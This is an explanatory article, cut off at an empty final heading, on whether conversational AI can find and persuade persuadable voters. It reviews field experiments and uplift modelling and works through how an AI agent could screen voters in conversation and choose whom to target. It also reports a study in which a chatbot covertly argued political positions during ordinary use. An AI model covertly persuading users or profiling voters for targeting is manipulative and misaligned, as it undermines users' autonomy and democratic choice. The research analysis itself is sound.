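# AI conversations that persuade voters, and the targeting of those who can be persuaded

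## What is a persuadable voter?

Voter persuasion is the attempt to change which candidate or policy a person supports. Campaigns have long used speeches, post, telephone calls, television adverts and door-to-door volunteers to do this. More recently, researchers have tested conversational AI for the same purpose. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to exchange messages with a person as a chatbot, a texting agent or a voice on the telephone. Such a system could argue for a candidate, and could also use the person's replies to estimate whether more argument is worth the effort, moving on to somebody else if not.

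Using AI conversations to target persuadable voters assumes that some voters are more persuadable than others and that a conversation can reveal which ones. Campaigns, journalists and pollsters use "persuadable" loosely, and much of the disagreement about the danger of AI persuasion comes from confusing its different meanings.

### One voter, two outcomes

A voter's persuadability is the difference between what she would do if a campaign telephoned her before an election and what she would do in the same election without the call. In symbols it is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with contact and Y(0) the outcome without it. If a vote for the campaign's candidate counts as 1 and a vote for the opponent as 0, the difference can be 1 (the call won her over), 0 (it made no difference) or −1 (it drove her away). Persuadability depends on both the person and the message, so someone may be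 open to an argument about hospital closures but not to one about taxes.

Statisticians use the term "potential outcomes" for what a voter would do with and without a treatment, such as a conversation with an AI. The textbook chapter *Causality* starts from the fact that at most one of these outcomes can be observed once the treatment has been applied. Asking the voter about the other outcome is a poor substitute for observing it, since she did not experience it either.

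Researchers therefore work with groups. They might toss a coin for each of 2,000 voters and telephone only those who come up heads. The coin makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference between them is due to the calls or to chance. If 52% of the first group and 50% of the second vote for the candidate, the average treatment effect is 2 percentage points. We can't tell from that average how individuals responded. The calls may have won over 2 people in every 100 and left the rest unchanged, or won over 12 and driven away 10. Researchers can get closer to individual effects by splitting the sample by something known beforehand, such as age or party, and comparing called with uncalled voters within each part, but each result is still an average for a smaller group. In practice, finding persuadable voters means finding kinds of people for whom the average effect is high.

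### Four invented voters

People often use "persuadable" to mean undecided, moderate, or willing to listen. Suppose the challenger's campaign calls the following four people.

Ruth tells a pollster three weeks before the vote that she is undecided. She said the same before each of the last five elections, then voted for the incumbent's party every time. She will do so again whether or not anyone calls to persuade her.

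Daniel holds moderate views on tax, immigration and most other issues. He decided in the spring to vote for the incumbent because he thinks she is competent, and nothing in the call is relevant to her competence.

Priya says she is always happy to hear the other side. She listens to a caller for ten minutes and asks good questions, but she still votes for the incumbent, as she had planned.

Tom has the incumbent's sign in his garden and says his mind is made up. During the call he learns that she voted to close the hospital where his wife works, which he would not otherwise have found out before voting. He checks, finds it is true, and votes for the challenger.

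Ruth is undecided, Daniel is moderate, and Priya has high stated openness, meaning she says or shows that she is willing to reconsider. Only Tom is persuadable by this call, and a campaign that screened for the other three qualities would have left him off its list. Many real undecided voters may well be persuadable, but that needs to be tested by experiment, because a voter can be undecided without being persuadable.

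### Points, votes and standard deviations

Many persuasion studies ask people to rate a candidate, or their agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100. Each unit is called a scale point. Elections instead count the people on each side, and the two measures can differ greatly.

Suppose that among 100 voters, 45 rate a candidate at 20, ten at 48 and 45 at 80, and each votes for the candidate if their rating is above 50. The candidate gets 45 votes. If a conversation raises every rating by 4 points, the middle ten move from 48 to 52 and the candidate gets 55 votes. If those ten had started at 40, they would have ended at 44 and the candidate would still have 45 votes. The same 4-point rise adds ten votes in one electorate and none in the other, and in neither does it add 4% of the vote. The number of votes gained depends on how many people start just below 50, which the average rating doesn't show.

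To compare results from different scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The ratings of the 100 voters have a standard deviation of about 28.5 points in both versions of the example, so the 4-point move is 0.14 standard deviations. Votes in an evenly split two-candidate race have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a shift of one percentage point equals 0.02 standard deviations. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017) use this conversion in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* to express survey answers as approximate vote shares. The conversion is only a rough guide. For the invented electorate it gives a shift of 7 percentage points, when the true shift was 10 points in one version and zero in the other.

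Real data show a milder version of the same gap. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had people discuss with a chatbot whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Average support across three related questions rose by 0.363 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 9 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The share of people who agreed with the statement about tuition rose by about 13 percentage points.

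Changing whom a person votes for (persuasion) is different from changing whether they vote at all (mobilisation). In a two-candidate race, a voter who switches moves the lead by two, because the opponent loses a vote and the candidate gains one. The lead moves by one when a supporter who would have stayed at home votes, or when one of the opponent's supporters is discouraged from voting. A survey that measures only preferences will miss both of these turnout effects.

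### Receiving and accepting

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that to be persuaded, a person must first receive a message, which means being exposed to it and understanding it, and then accept it. He tied both steps to attention. According to his axioms, as quoted in Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, people who are more engaged with an issue receive more messages about it, and people resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash.

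The two steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument runs against the leanings of three people:

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting, once received | Chance of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Middling | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

In ordinary life, the person in the middle is the most likely to change. If a researcher pays all three to read the argument, every figure in the first column becomes 100%, and the inattentive person becomes the easiest to persuade. Survey experiments do this. They measure the second step, and they may give a misleading picture of who is persuadable outside the survey.

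The evidence for Zaller's account of the second step, acceptance, is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested the theory using interviews with 3,609 voters over the 47 days of Canada's 1988 election campaign, which turned on a free trade agreement with the United States. Reception worked roughly as Zaller predicted, with 65% of the most politically aware third knowing where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But among people who had received the messages, the most aware were no more likely than others to follow their prior leanings, as his account of acceptance says they should be. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a fierce, well-publicised fight, anyone who hears the arguments can connect them to their own values. One election cannot disprove the theory, but this result is a reason to trust the division into two steps more than the rule about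 who resists.

The third part of Zaller's model concerns measurement. People answer survey questions by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come most easily. An opinion recorded minutes after a conversation may therefore partly reflect how recent the conversation was. Two decades after the book, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still judged the core model sound but conceded a larger problem. Research by Gabriel Lenz had found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on issues and then give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," Zaller wrote. So a study that changes people's opinions on a policy does not necessarily change their votes.

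### The record before conversational AI

Kalla and Broockman assembled the main evidence on what ordinary campaigning achieves. They pooled 40 earlier field experiments, meaning randomized studies in the setting where people would normally meet the persuasion, and added nine studies of their own with the canvassing organisation Working America. The earlier experiments covered post, telephone calls, canvassing and some advertising in American elections. Their averages depend heavily on the kind of contest and the date:

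| Contest and timing of contact | Average effect on the vote, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

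Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that one voter in 800 is persuaded in the last two months of a general election. They say the most optimistic reading of the earlier studies gives one in 175. They regard both the average effect and its practical importance as essentially zero.

Their own experiments addressed the possibility that campaigns have little effect only because voters ignore leaflets and adverts. Voters first completed a long online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them with either a case for a candidate or an unrelated placebo script. Later surveys compared people who had come to the door for one or the other, so everyone in the comparison had spoken to a canvasser face to face. Voters received the message but were largely unpersuaded. With these studies included, personal contact close to a general election moved the vote by 0.58 percentage points, with an interval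 from −0.50 to 1.66.

Incompetent canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, where every contender belonged to the same party. Kalla and Broockman argue that in a general election most people choose by party label, and that by the autumn voters have already heard from the news whatever a canvasser could tell them. But a few campaigns that searched unusually hard for persuadable voters seem to have found some.

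Working America had more success getting people to the polls, raising turnout by nearly two percentage points in North Carolina in 2016. That is about 20 extra voters per 1,000 people reached, which would add 20 votes to the candidate's lead if all of them backed the candidate. Persuasion at the average rate of 0.58 points would switch about six people per 1,000 and move the lead by about twelve votes.

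A more controlled study of advertising had similar results. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, members of a YouGov polling panel watched either current campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then answered a short survey. The 49 campaign adverts moved the candidate's favourability by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. They moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

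The study also looked for types of voter who responded more. Independents, whom many people would consider the most persuadable, responded no more than Democrats or Republicans, although the estimate for them is imprecise. Kalla and Broockman likewise found that door-to-door canvassing had no consistent effect on independents. Coppock and colleagues conclude that effects differ little from person to person and that campaigns should be cautious about paying for elaborate targeting.

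That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. The paper's own estimate is that the true effects on vote choice vary across subgroups and adverts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Most would then lie between about −3 and +5 points, and a campaign in a close race would pay well to know which subgroups and adverts produce the largest effects. *Errata*, a later list of eight corrections to the article, changes the p-value of a statistical test for such differences in vote choice from 0.96 to 0.0961. The corrected value is much closer to the usual threshold but still misses it, and none of the corrections alters a conclusion. The experiments did not measure personality or interest in politics, so they cannot rule out differences by either.

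Both bodies of work mostly estimate the effect of adding one contact or advert to a campaign that already has many. Small effects might add up over thousands of broadcasts, but neither study tests this.

### What a conversation adds

An advert gives every viewer the same words, whether they agree, object or have misunderstood. A language model can ask what a person thinks and respond to their answer. Chen and colleagues expect this to make extended conversations more persuasive than single messages, because people take a more active part and the argument can follow their concerns. Human canvassers already work this way, though a language model can do it without a trained person at every door. Working America's script had canvassers first ask which issue mattered most to the voter's family and which candidate they preferred, then build their case on that issue.

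Comparing AI conversations with older methods requires attention to units. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that political advertising shifts vote choice by under one percentage point, while AI conversations shift candidate support by around 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The favourability result from Coppock and colleagues is more comparable to the AI figure, and is about 1.2 points when rescaled to 0 to 100. The match is still imperfect, because favourability measures how much people like one candidate, while the support scale measures which of two candidates they prefer.

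Chen and colleagues published a sample conversation that shows what a chatbot can learn about a person while talking to them. A participant objects that cheaper college fees should go to people who have followed the legal route. The chatbot replies that many of the students who haven't done so have no legal route to follow, and asks whether the participant would be open to hearing why. The participant says yes. The chatbot now has a specific objection to address and a stated willingness to listen, though most polite people would say yes to that question.

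## How could an AI agent find persuadable voters by talking to them?

Campaigns have long searched databases for persuadable voters. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can choose and take actions as well as write text, could use the same databases and add what each voter tells it. How much the conversations would help depends partly on how well the older methods work.

### Voter files and support scores

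An American campaign starts with a voter file, a list of registered voters that typically gives each person's age, sex, address and whether they voted in past elections. Some states also publish party registration. The file can't show whom anyone voted for, because the ballot is secret. Campaigns add commercial data and the answers people gave to earlier callers.

Analysts turn these records into scores. In *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, Nickerson and Rogers (2014) describe three kinds. A behaviour score estimates how likely someone is to vote, donate or volunteer. A support score, from 0 to 100, estimates how likely someone is to prefer the campaign's candidate. The campaign asks a sample of voters which candidate they prefer and uses their answers to predict everyone else's preferences. A responsiveness score estimates how someone would react to being contacted. It is the closest of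 the three to a measure of persuadability and the hardest to get right.

Campaigns often used a middling support score as a substitute for a measure of persuadability. But if 100 people have a score of 50, the campaign knows only that about half of them prefer its candidate. Each of the 100 may have firm views. Chris Wyant, who directed Barack Obama's 2012 general election campaign in Ohio, said in MIT Technology Review's *How Obama Wrangled Data to Win His Second Term* (2012), "The scores in the middle are the people we know less about."

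Experiments have found persuadable voters outside the middle of the scale of predicted support. In 2006 the women's group Emily's List mailed leaflets supporting Democratic candidates for governor. The leaflets barely moved voters in the middle and had a far greater effect on voters the models classed as soft Republicans. In July 2012 the Obama campaign tested messages about equal pay and women's health, and the strongest response came from voters the models had rated only 20 to 40% likely to support Obama.

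### Learning from trial calls

An uplift model predicts how much contact would change each person's behaviour. A campaign builds one by running a randomized trial and looking for traits that are associated with a large effect.

Early in 2012, the Obama campaign used volunteer phone calls to look for persuadable voters. Nickerson (2025), who ran the trial as the campaign's director of experiments, describes it in *Persuasion and Persistence*. The campaign paired similar voters across 19 states and randomly chose one of each pair to be called. Over about a month, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls. Two to five days after each attempted call, a polling firm that didn't know about the experiment interviewed people from both groups, 18,554 in total.

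Among people who named a candidate, 48% of those assigned to receive calls chose Obama, compared with 46% of the others. Only 38% of the interviewees assigned to receive calls had spoken to a volunteer, so the estimated effect of a completed call was about 5 points, with a standard error of 2. This effect is well above the near-zero average Kalla and Broockman found for the last two months of general elections. But these calls came nine months before the vote, and by June the campaign could no longer detect any effect.

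Analysts then identified the traits of people whose views seemed to have shifted and used them to give voters a persuasion score from 0 to 10. An analyst from the campaign, quoted in Machine Learning Times, calls the method uplift modelling. According to Nickerson, the campaign based its television, digital and field targeting mainly on this score. The most obvious of the campaign's several checks on the score was whether high scorers were more likely to tell pollsters they were undecided. This is weak evidence, because a high score for Ruth, the invented voter who is undecided before every election and always votes the same way, would count as a success.

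A better check is to build the model on part of a trial and see whether it picks out responsive people in the rest. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects from Randomized Experiments* (Imai and Strauss, 2011) does this with three earlier trials. It also explains that predicting the vote isn't enough, because a trait can predict it very well and still be useless for choosing whom to contact, if contact has the same effect on people with and without that trait.

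The benefit of targeting differed greatly between the two trials. In the first, a text message on the day before the 2006 election raised turnout by 3 points among about 8,000 newly registered people. Those aged 20 to 24 responded strongly and those aged 18 and 19 hardly at all. If a campaign could text only a tenth of the list, choosing recipients with the model would have raised turnout over three times as much as choosing them at random. A campaign that could text everyone would have gained nothing by being selective. The second trial covered more than 300,000 people in Michigan. Postcards showing people their own and their neighbours' voting records raised turnout from 30% to 38%, but the model found almost no differences in how people responded that were worth using to choose recipients.

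In the third trial, which involved persuasion, a liberal group canvassed for two Democratic candidates in Pennsylvania in 2006. It visited people it thought might be persuadable, and the visits helped the Republicans. Imai and Strauss therefore looked for the voters whose visits would help the Republicans most. Visiting the best 10% of voters raised the Republican chance of winning about as much as visiting 70% at random. The traits useful for choosing these voters included party loyalty, interest in politics and views on abortion, which came from survey answers and not from the voter file. This suggests that asking questions could help find persuadable voters. However, the survey was done after the election, so the visits may have changed some of the answers.

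The political scientist Eitan Hersh argues in *Persuadable Voters in the Eyes of the Persuaders* (2015) that essentially nothing in public, commercial or party data reveals who is persuadable. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Voters, Algorithms, and Persuasion* (2015), he calls the data "little hints" that don't add up to an accurate picture, because persuadability is a psychological disposition and age, sex, party and neighbourhood are poor predictors of it. The Obama trial is compatible with his view, because a campaign that contacts millions of people can benefit from weak hints. Nobody knows how much Obama's campaign benefited. When The Intercept (2015) asked Nickerson whether anyone could quantify what big data had added, he said no.

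### The same search inside a conversation

If records give only hints about who can be persuaded, a campaign can ask voters directly. Nickerson and Rogers say that the most valuable information campaigns acquire comes from citizens' own behaviour and direct responses. In the Obama calls, volunteers asked whom the person would support and whether they were 100% certain, then followed a script that depended on the answers. People certain to support Obama heard a request to volunteer, those certain to support the Republican usually got a polite goodbye, and everyone else heard the case for Obama. An AI agent could ask more open questions and adjust its plan as the person answered.

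Suppose the challenger's agent texts Tom, the invented voter with the incumbent's sign in his garden, and he texts back. The agent now knows that the number works and that Tom will talk, which it couldn't be sure of from the file. Most people don't respond. When Chen and colleagues ran adverts offering a dollar for a chat with their bot, 8,253 people saw one, 102 sent the bot a message and 73 sent at least two.

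For example, an agent asks a voter named Tom which candidate he supports and why. He says the incumbent, because she protects local services, and adds that his mind is made up. The agent might have inferred his party from a voter file, but not this reason.

Next, the agent estimates how much a conversation would change Tom's vote. If it goes by his stated certainty, it will estimate almost no change and probably stop. If it compares his reason with the facts, it will notice that he doesn't seem to know she voted to close the hospital, and raise the estimate. The agent might have the language model judge this from his replies. It could also use an uplift model trained on earlier conversations, but that requires an unusual trial in which researchers put the opening questions to everyone and then decide at random who hears the argument. If the control group were left alone instead, it would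 have no replies to compare with Tom's.

Suppose the agent tells Tom, a voter, about the hospital vote, and he asks where it got that information. His question could mean interest or disbelief, and his next message should help to show which. After each reply, the agent revises its estimate of how persuadable he is and decides whether to continue, stop, return in a week once he has had time to check, or pass him to a volunteer who used to work at the hospital. By then, his replies will have shown which claim he disputed and whether he wants to hear more.

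The least reliable step is judging from a voter's replies whether they can be persuaded. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small language model to recognise successful persuasion, then tested the classifiers on conversations in which one person urges another to give to charity. The classifiers did poorly for the first seven turns and best around turns 8 to 12, when people usually say whether they will give. They mostly recognised decisions that people had already announced, which is of little use to an agent choosing whom to persuade.

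The model also made mistakes. In one failed appeal, the estimated chance of success jumped when the person signed off with "Have a nice day!" In another conversation, a request for clarification lowered the score for agreeableness. Early signs of a disagreeable or anxious manner identified many of the people who would refuse, but signs of an agreeable or calm manner were poor at identifying those who would give. Larger models may assess people more accurately than this one, which had only 3 billion parameters.

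In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from the language model GPT-5. The researchers sorted 84 people by the pattern of their ratings. 44 barely moved, while the other 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. An agent that relied on the early movement would overestimate how persuadable those 40 were. The division is rough, because the sorting method would split almost any set of ratings into two groups. Voters in a real campaign also wouldn't rate their agreement after each message.

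A voter's replies can also help the agent choose its next argument. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of AI persuaders, describes one that succeeds after noticing that its client is a lab technician, and another that fails when it recommends journaling to a client who wants quick results.

### Deciding whom to contact

An agent with estimates for many people needs a rule for choosing among them. It should contact a person when

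chance of a conversation × expected change in vote × chance of voting × value of a vote there > cost of the attempt.

The expected change in vote is the rise in the probability that this person, if they vote, chooses the candidate. Suppose 16% of attempts lead to a conversation, as in the Obama trial, a conversation raises that probability by 5 percentage points, and the person has an 80% chance of voting. One attempt then gains an expected 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0064 votes, or one vote for every 156 attempts. A campaign willing to pay $100 for a vote should spend up to 64 cents on the attempt. If it can't fund every worthwhile attempt, it should start with those expected to gain the most votes per dollar.

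A vote is more valuable where the race is close. In September 2012 the Obama campaign aired 68 adverts in one week in Dothan, Alabama, which puzzled Mitt Romney's analysts because Alabama was safely Republican. But Dothan's stations also reached about 9,000 voters across the border in Florida, where the race was close. About 7,000 of them had voted Republican in 2008, so the Obama campaign was presumably seeking a small number of votes there.

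The rule leaves out any effect on turnout. Imai and Strauss include it by counting a vote for the candidate as 1, a vote for the opponent as −1 and anything else, including staying at home, as 0. They then compare the expected score with and without contact. Their planner also maximises the chance of winning the election rather than the number of votes, so extra votes matter most when the race is close.

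### Trying people out

The expected change is the hardest number in the rule to know, and an agent can learn it only by talking to voters. Suppose it has good evidence that conversations add 5 points among retired men. For people who have just moved to the district, its best guess is 3, but the true effect could be anywhere from −2 to 8. If it talks only to retired men, it will do reasonably well but may never discover a better audience, while spending too long on newcomers would waste conversations it could have had with retired men. A sensible agent explores uncertain groups early and concentrates on the promising ones as election day approaches, because it has less time left to use what it learns.

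Online advertising involves the same trade-off, but there a program can show two adverts and count the clicks within hours. Votes are secret, so a campaign has to survey both people it contacted and people it didn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect in an evenly divided group, it needs about 1,570 completed interviews with contacted people and the same number with uncontacted people. At the 9% response rate of the first Obama survey, it would have to try to interview roughly 35,000 people to learn about one type of voter. Asking people their views before the conversation as well as after it would reduce that number, but would also take up their time.

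An agent might therefore learn from something quicker and easier to measure, such as whether people say they agree. This would lead it to target Priya, who listens politely to everyone and votes as she had planned. It would target the candidate's existing supporters even more, because they agree with nearly everything, though their support can hardly increase. The agent's measured success rate would rise while it won fewer votes.

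Practising on simulated voters is another shortcut with a similar flaw. Moore and colleagues had five leading language models argue with simulated listeners, and compared them with a crude program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The program beat four of the five models when the listener was an ordinary language model playing a person, and all five when that listener was also given a map of related beliefs. The program came last only when the listener's beliefs changed according to explicit rules designed to match how people update. An agent trained on the wrong simulation could learn that repetition works better than argument.

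### What selection would save

Even an agent that learned from the right evidence might gain little from being selective. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to vote, and a full conversation would raise the chance of voting for the candidate by 15 percentage points for 200 of them and by 2.5 points for the other 800. The average increase would be 5 points.

| Who gets a full conversation | Conversations | Votes gained | Votes per 100 conversations |
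|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| People flagged by an imperfect screen | 360 | 24 | 6.7 |
| Only the 200 most responsive | 200 | 30 | 15 |

Perfect selection triples the yield of each conversation, but the imperfect screen raises it only from 5 to 6.7 votes per 100 conversations. The screen flags 60% of the responsive people and 30% of the rest. Because the less responsive group is four times as large, it makes up 240 of the 360 people flagged. Talking to the 640 people passed over would have produced another 26 votes.

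Whether that is worthwhile depends on when the screening happens. In one test by Chen and colleagues, attracting people to a chatbot cost about $3.63 per person in advertising, and running the model cost about $0.05 per person. At those prices, full conversations with all 1,000 people would cost $3,680, or about $74 a vote.

Now suppose the agent screens people by talking to them. It has to attract all 1,000 before it can question any of them, so it still spends $3,630 on advertising. Say the screen takes the first fifth of each conversation and costs a cent, and the agent stops there with the 640 people it doesn't flag. It saves 4 cents on each, or $25.60 in total, and gives up 26 votes. The cost of a vote rises to about $152. Even if the agent identified the 200 most responsive people without error, stopping early with everyone else would raise the cost to about $122. (Both figures assume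 that people who leave after the opening questions don't change their minds at all.)

The allocation rule gives the same answer. Once somebody is talking, the advertising money has already been spent, and the only further cost is model time. If a vote is worth $100 and the person has an 80% chance of voting, another 4 cents of conversation is worthwhile if it raises their chance of supporting the campaign's side by more than 0.05 percentage points. The agent should stop if it expects more argument to put the person off, but otherwise it has almost no financial reason to end the conversation.

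Selection saves much more money when it happens before contact. If the campaign could apply the same imperfect screen to its records and pay to attract only the 360 people flagged, each vote would cost about $55. Conversations could help by showing which kinds of people respond, so that the campaign can choose the next batch from its files. The Obama campaign used its trial calls this way, but the approach is open to Hersh's objection that the files contain little information useful for choosing people.

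Screening by conversation makes more sense when something other than model time is scarce. A phone network or platform may limit how many messages a campaign can send, and a voter may ignore further messages after one long exchange. Volunteers' time is scarcer still. Suppose the agent has spoken briefly to all 1,000 people, volunteers can telephone only 100 of them, and those calls have the effects given above. Calling 100 people at random would gain 5 votes, calling those chosen by the imperfect screen would gain 6.7, and calling those chosen by a perfect screen would gain 15.

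## Can anyone predict who will change their mind?

Targeting is worthwhile only if some people respond much more than others and can be identified before the conversation starts. In the invented electorate above, one person in five was six times as responsive as the rest. Differences among real voters have been much harder to establish.

### Campaigns that seemed to find the right voters

Kalla and Broockman found a near-zero average effect in general elections, with an exception based on three cases. They saw signs of persuasion where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters.

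*Can Inaccurate Beliefs About Incumbents be Changed?* (Rogers and Nickerson, 2013) describes the clearest example, from the 2008 US Senate race in Oregon. Many voters wrongly believed that the Republican incumbent supported abortion rights. Campaigners surveyed voters, selected those who said they were pro-choice, and wrote to and phoned them to correct the mistake. A third of the misinformed participants changed their belief about the senator. Kalla and Broockman estimate the effect on the vote at 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 6.64).

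The campaigners found these voters by asking a question, as an AI agent could. The voters responded because they had a fact wrong and the truth conflicted with their own views, much like Tom and the hospital. If the senator had held the position they expected, there would have been no such voters to find. The experiment is also limited evidence for selection, because everyone in it had passed the screen. It didn't test how the same post would affect other voters, though Kalla and Broockman think opponents of abortion might have reacted against it. The method also reaches only people who answer surveys, and most voters don't.

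The other two cases come from Working America's canvassing in 2016. The organisation ran randomised trials, looked for groups of voters who had responded, and sent its canvassers mainly to those groups in the last weeks of the campaign. In North Carolina, canvassers had left flyers criticising the Republican governor over a law on which toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to move towards the Democrat and white voters away from him. Staff hadn't foreseen this and took many white voters off the list. In Ohio they made a similar adjustment for the presidential race.

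The effects before and after these changes, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Race | Before retargeting | After retargeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, president | −0.03 (−3.98 to 3.92) | 2.75 (0.30 to 5.20) |
| Ohio, Senate | −0.14 (−5.93 to 5.65) | −0.83 (−4.84 to 3.19) |
| North Carolina, president | −1.28 (−5.14 to 2.57) | −1.00 (−3.94 to 1.94) |
| North Carolina, Senate | 2.22 (−3.92 to 8.36) | 2.50 (−3.38 to 8.38) |
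| North Carolina, governor (flyer) | 3.70 (−0.77 to 8.17) | 3.50 (−0.42 to 7.42) |

Only the Ohio presidential estimate rose noticeably. After retargeting, the four canvassing estimates average about 0.9 points, with an interval from roughly −1.2 to 3.0. The later figures also come from a weaker design, in which Kalla and Broockman surveyed voters repeatedly and compared changes among people the canvassers had reached with changes among everyone else. That comparison is misleading if the two groups' views were already changing differently. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three successes may be flukes.

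Kalla and Broockman sounded more confident in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for practitioners. They report that targeting based on early experiments gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. The 5.6 is about twice the gap between the two Ohio presidential estimates, so it may count each switched vote as two. None of the Senate estimates in the table would give a figure close to 9.3.

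### Who moves when an AI does the arguing

Researchers can look for differences between people more directly in experiments with conversational AI, because they usually know a good deal about each participant. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

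On the ballot measure, strong opponents moved 14.8 scale points towards "yes" and strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards "no", each compared with a control group. A campaign targeting moderates would have missed both groups. It is less clear that opponents were easier to move than supporters, because there were only 99 strong opponents and 209 strong supporters, and the 9-point gap between their effects has an interval from about 0 to 19 points.

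In the American presidential experiment, the effect on intended votes was about the same whichever candidate people initially supported. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two groups responded in different ways. A chatbot arguing for Harris could win over some Trump supporters while making Harris supporters more likely to vote. Anyone predicting who will respond would need to specify whether they mean switching candidates or becoming more likely to vote.

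Lin and colleagues also used a causal forest, a method that repeatedly divides people into groups whose treatment effects seem to differ and averages the results. In both Canada and Poland, it could use age, income, ideology, political interest, trust in AI and about a dozen other characteristics. In Canada it relied most on trust in AI, with trusting people moving further. In Poland it relied most on age, with older people moving less. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance. The differences between the two forests may reflect real national differences or noise, but a campaign could not safely use the Canadian results to choose whom to target in Poland.

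Which people are easier to persuade can depend on the form of persuasion, as shown by a field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). For one group, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income during ordinary use. Another group had a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The covert arguments moved opponents of basic income more than supporters (0.057 versus 0.022 standard deviations), while the open conversation moved supporters more than opponents (0.42 versus 0.22).

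Opponents probably moved further under covert persuasion because they heard more of it. Favourable remarks about basic income were easier for the chatbot to slip into the conversation than unfavourable ones. When everyone had to hear the argument, supporters were easier to persuade. This is Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A campaign that studied only the covert results would have wrongly concluded that opponents were more likely to accept the argument.

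Holding a moderate view was also a poor predictor of who would change their mind. The effect of the covert conversation did not vary with how far people started from the midpoint of the scale. The open conversation had a somewhat smaller effect on people further from the midpoint, but this pattern became unreliable when Velez and colleagues excluded participants who had started neutral. As in Canada, users who trusted the chatbot moved more than those who didn't, but a gap of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

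Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded to see where AI had the largest advantage over human persuaders. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively unfavourable to the position and 3.7 among those who started out relatively favourable. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points against 5.4 among those who knew more. These results are easy to misread because they compare AI with human persuaders and don't show which people are most likely to change their minds.

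An AI's advantage over a human persuader is the difference between their effects, so it doesn't show who is persuadable. Suppose an AI moves one group by 12 points and a human moves it by 4, while in a second group the AI's effect is 14 points and the human's is 10. The AI's advantage is 8 points in the first group and only 4 in the second, even though the AI moves the second group more.

### Room to move

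Some differences in how far people move come from the measuring scale. An argument that closes a tenth of the distance between anyone's rating and 100 would take one person from 20 to 28 and another from 90 to 91. The first moves eight times as far, though the argument worked on both in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference they found between people with different starting opinions.

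Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, and more than half answered 100%. The chatbots had much less effect on their answers than on those of less certain supporters. Among Trump supporters who gave a lower figure, the pro-Trump chatbot raised the answer by 4.0 points compared with the pro-Harris one, while the difference was 0.8 points among those already at 100%. For Harris supporters and the pro-Harris chatbot, the figures were 5.2 and 0.5 points.

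Before-and-after ratings alone can also mislead about who is persuadable. In Canada, supporters of Mark Carney who put their chance of voting below 100% raised it by 5.4 points after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot, while those at 100% lowered theirs by 1.2. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern even if the chatbot persuaded no one, because people who happen to give an unusually low answer tend to give a more typical one next time, and people at the top of a scale cannot go up. When Lin and colleagues compared Carney supporters who had talked with the pro-Carney chatbot with others who had talked with its rival, the average effect was only 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.7.

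An AI agent trained on before-and-after changes would therefore learn to seek out people whose first answer was unusual for them. These people would appear to have been persuaded, but many would have given the same second answer after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

### Why differences need such large samples

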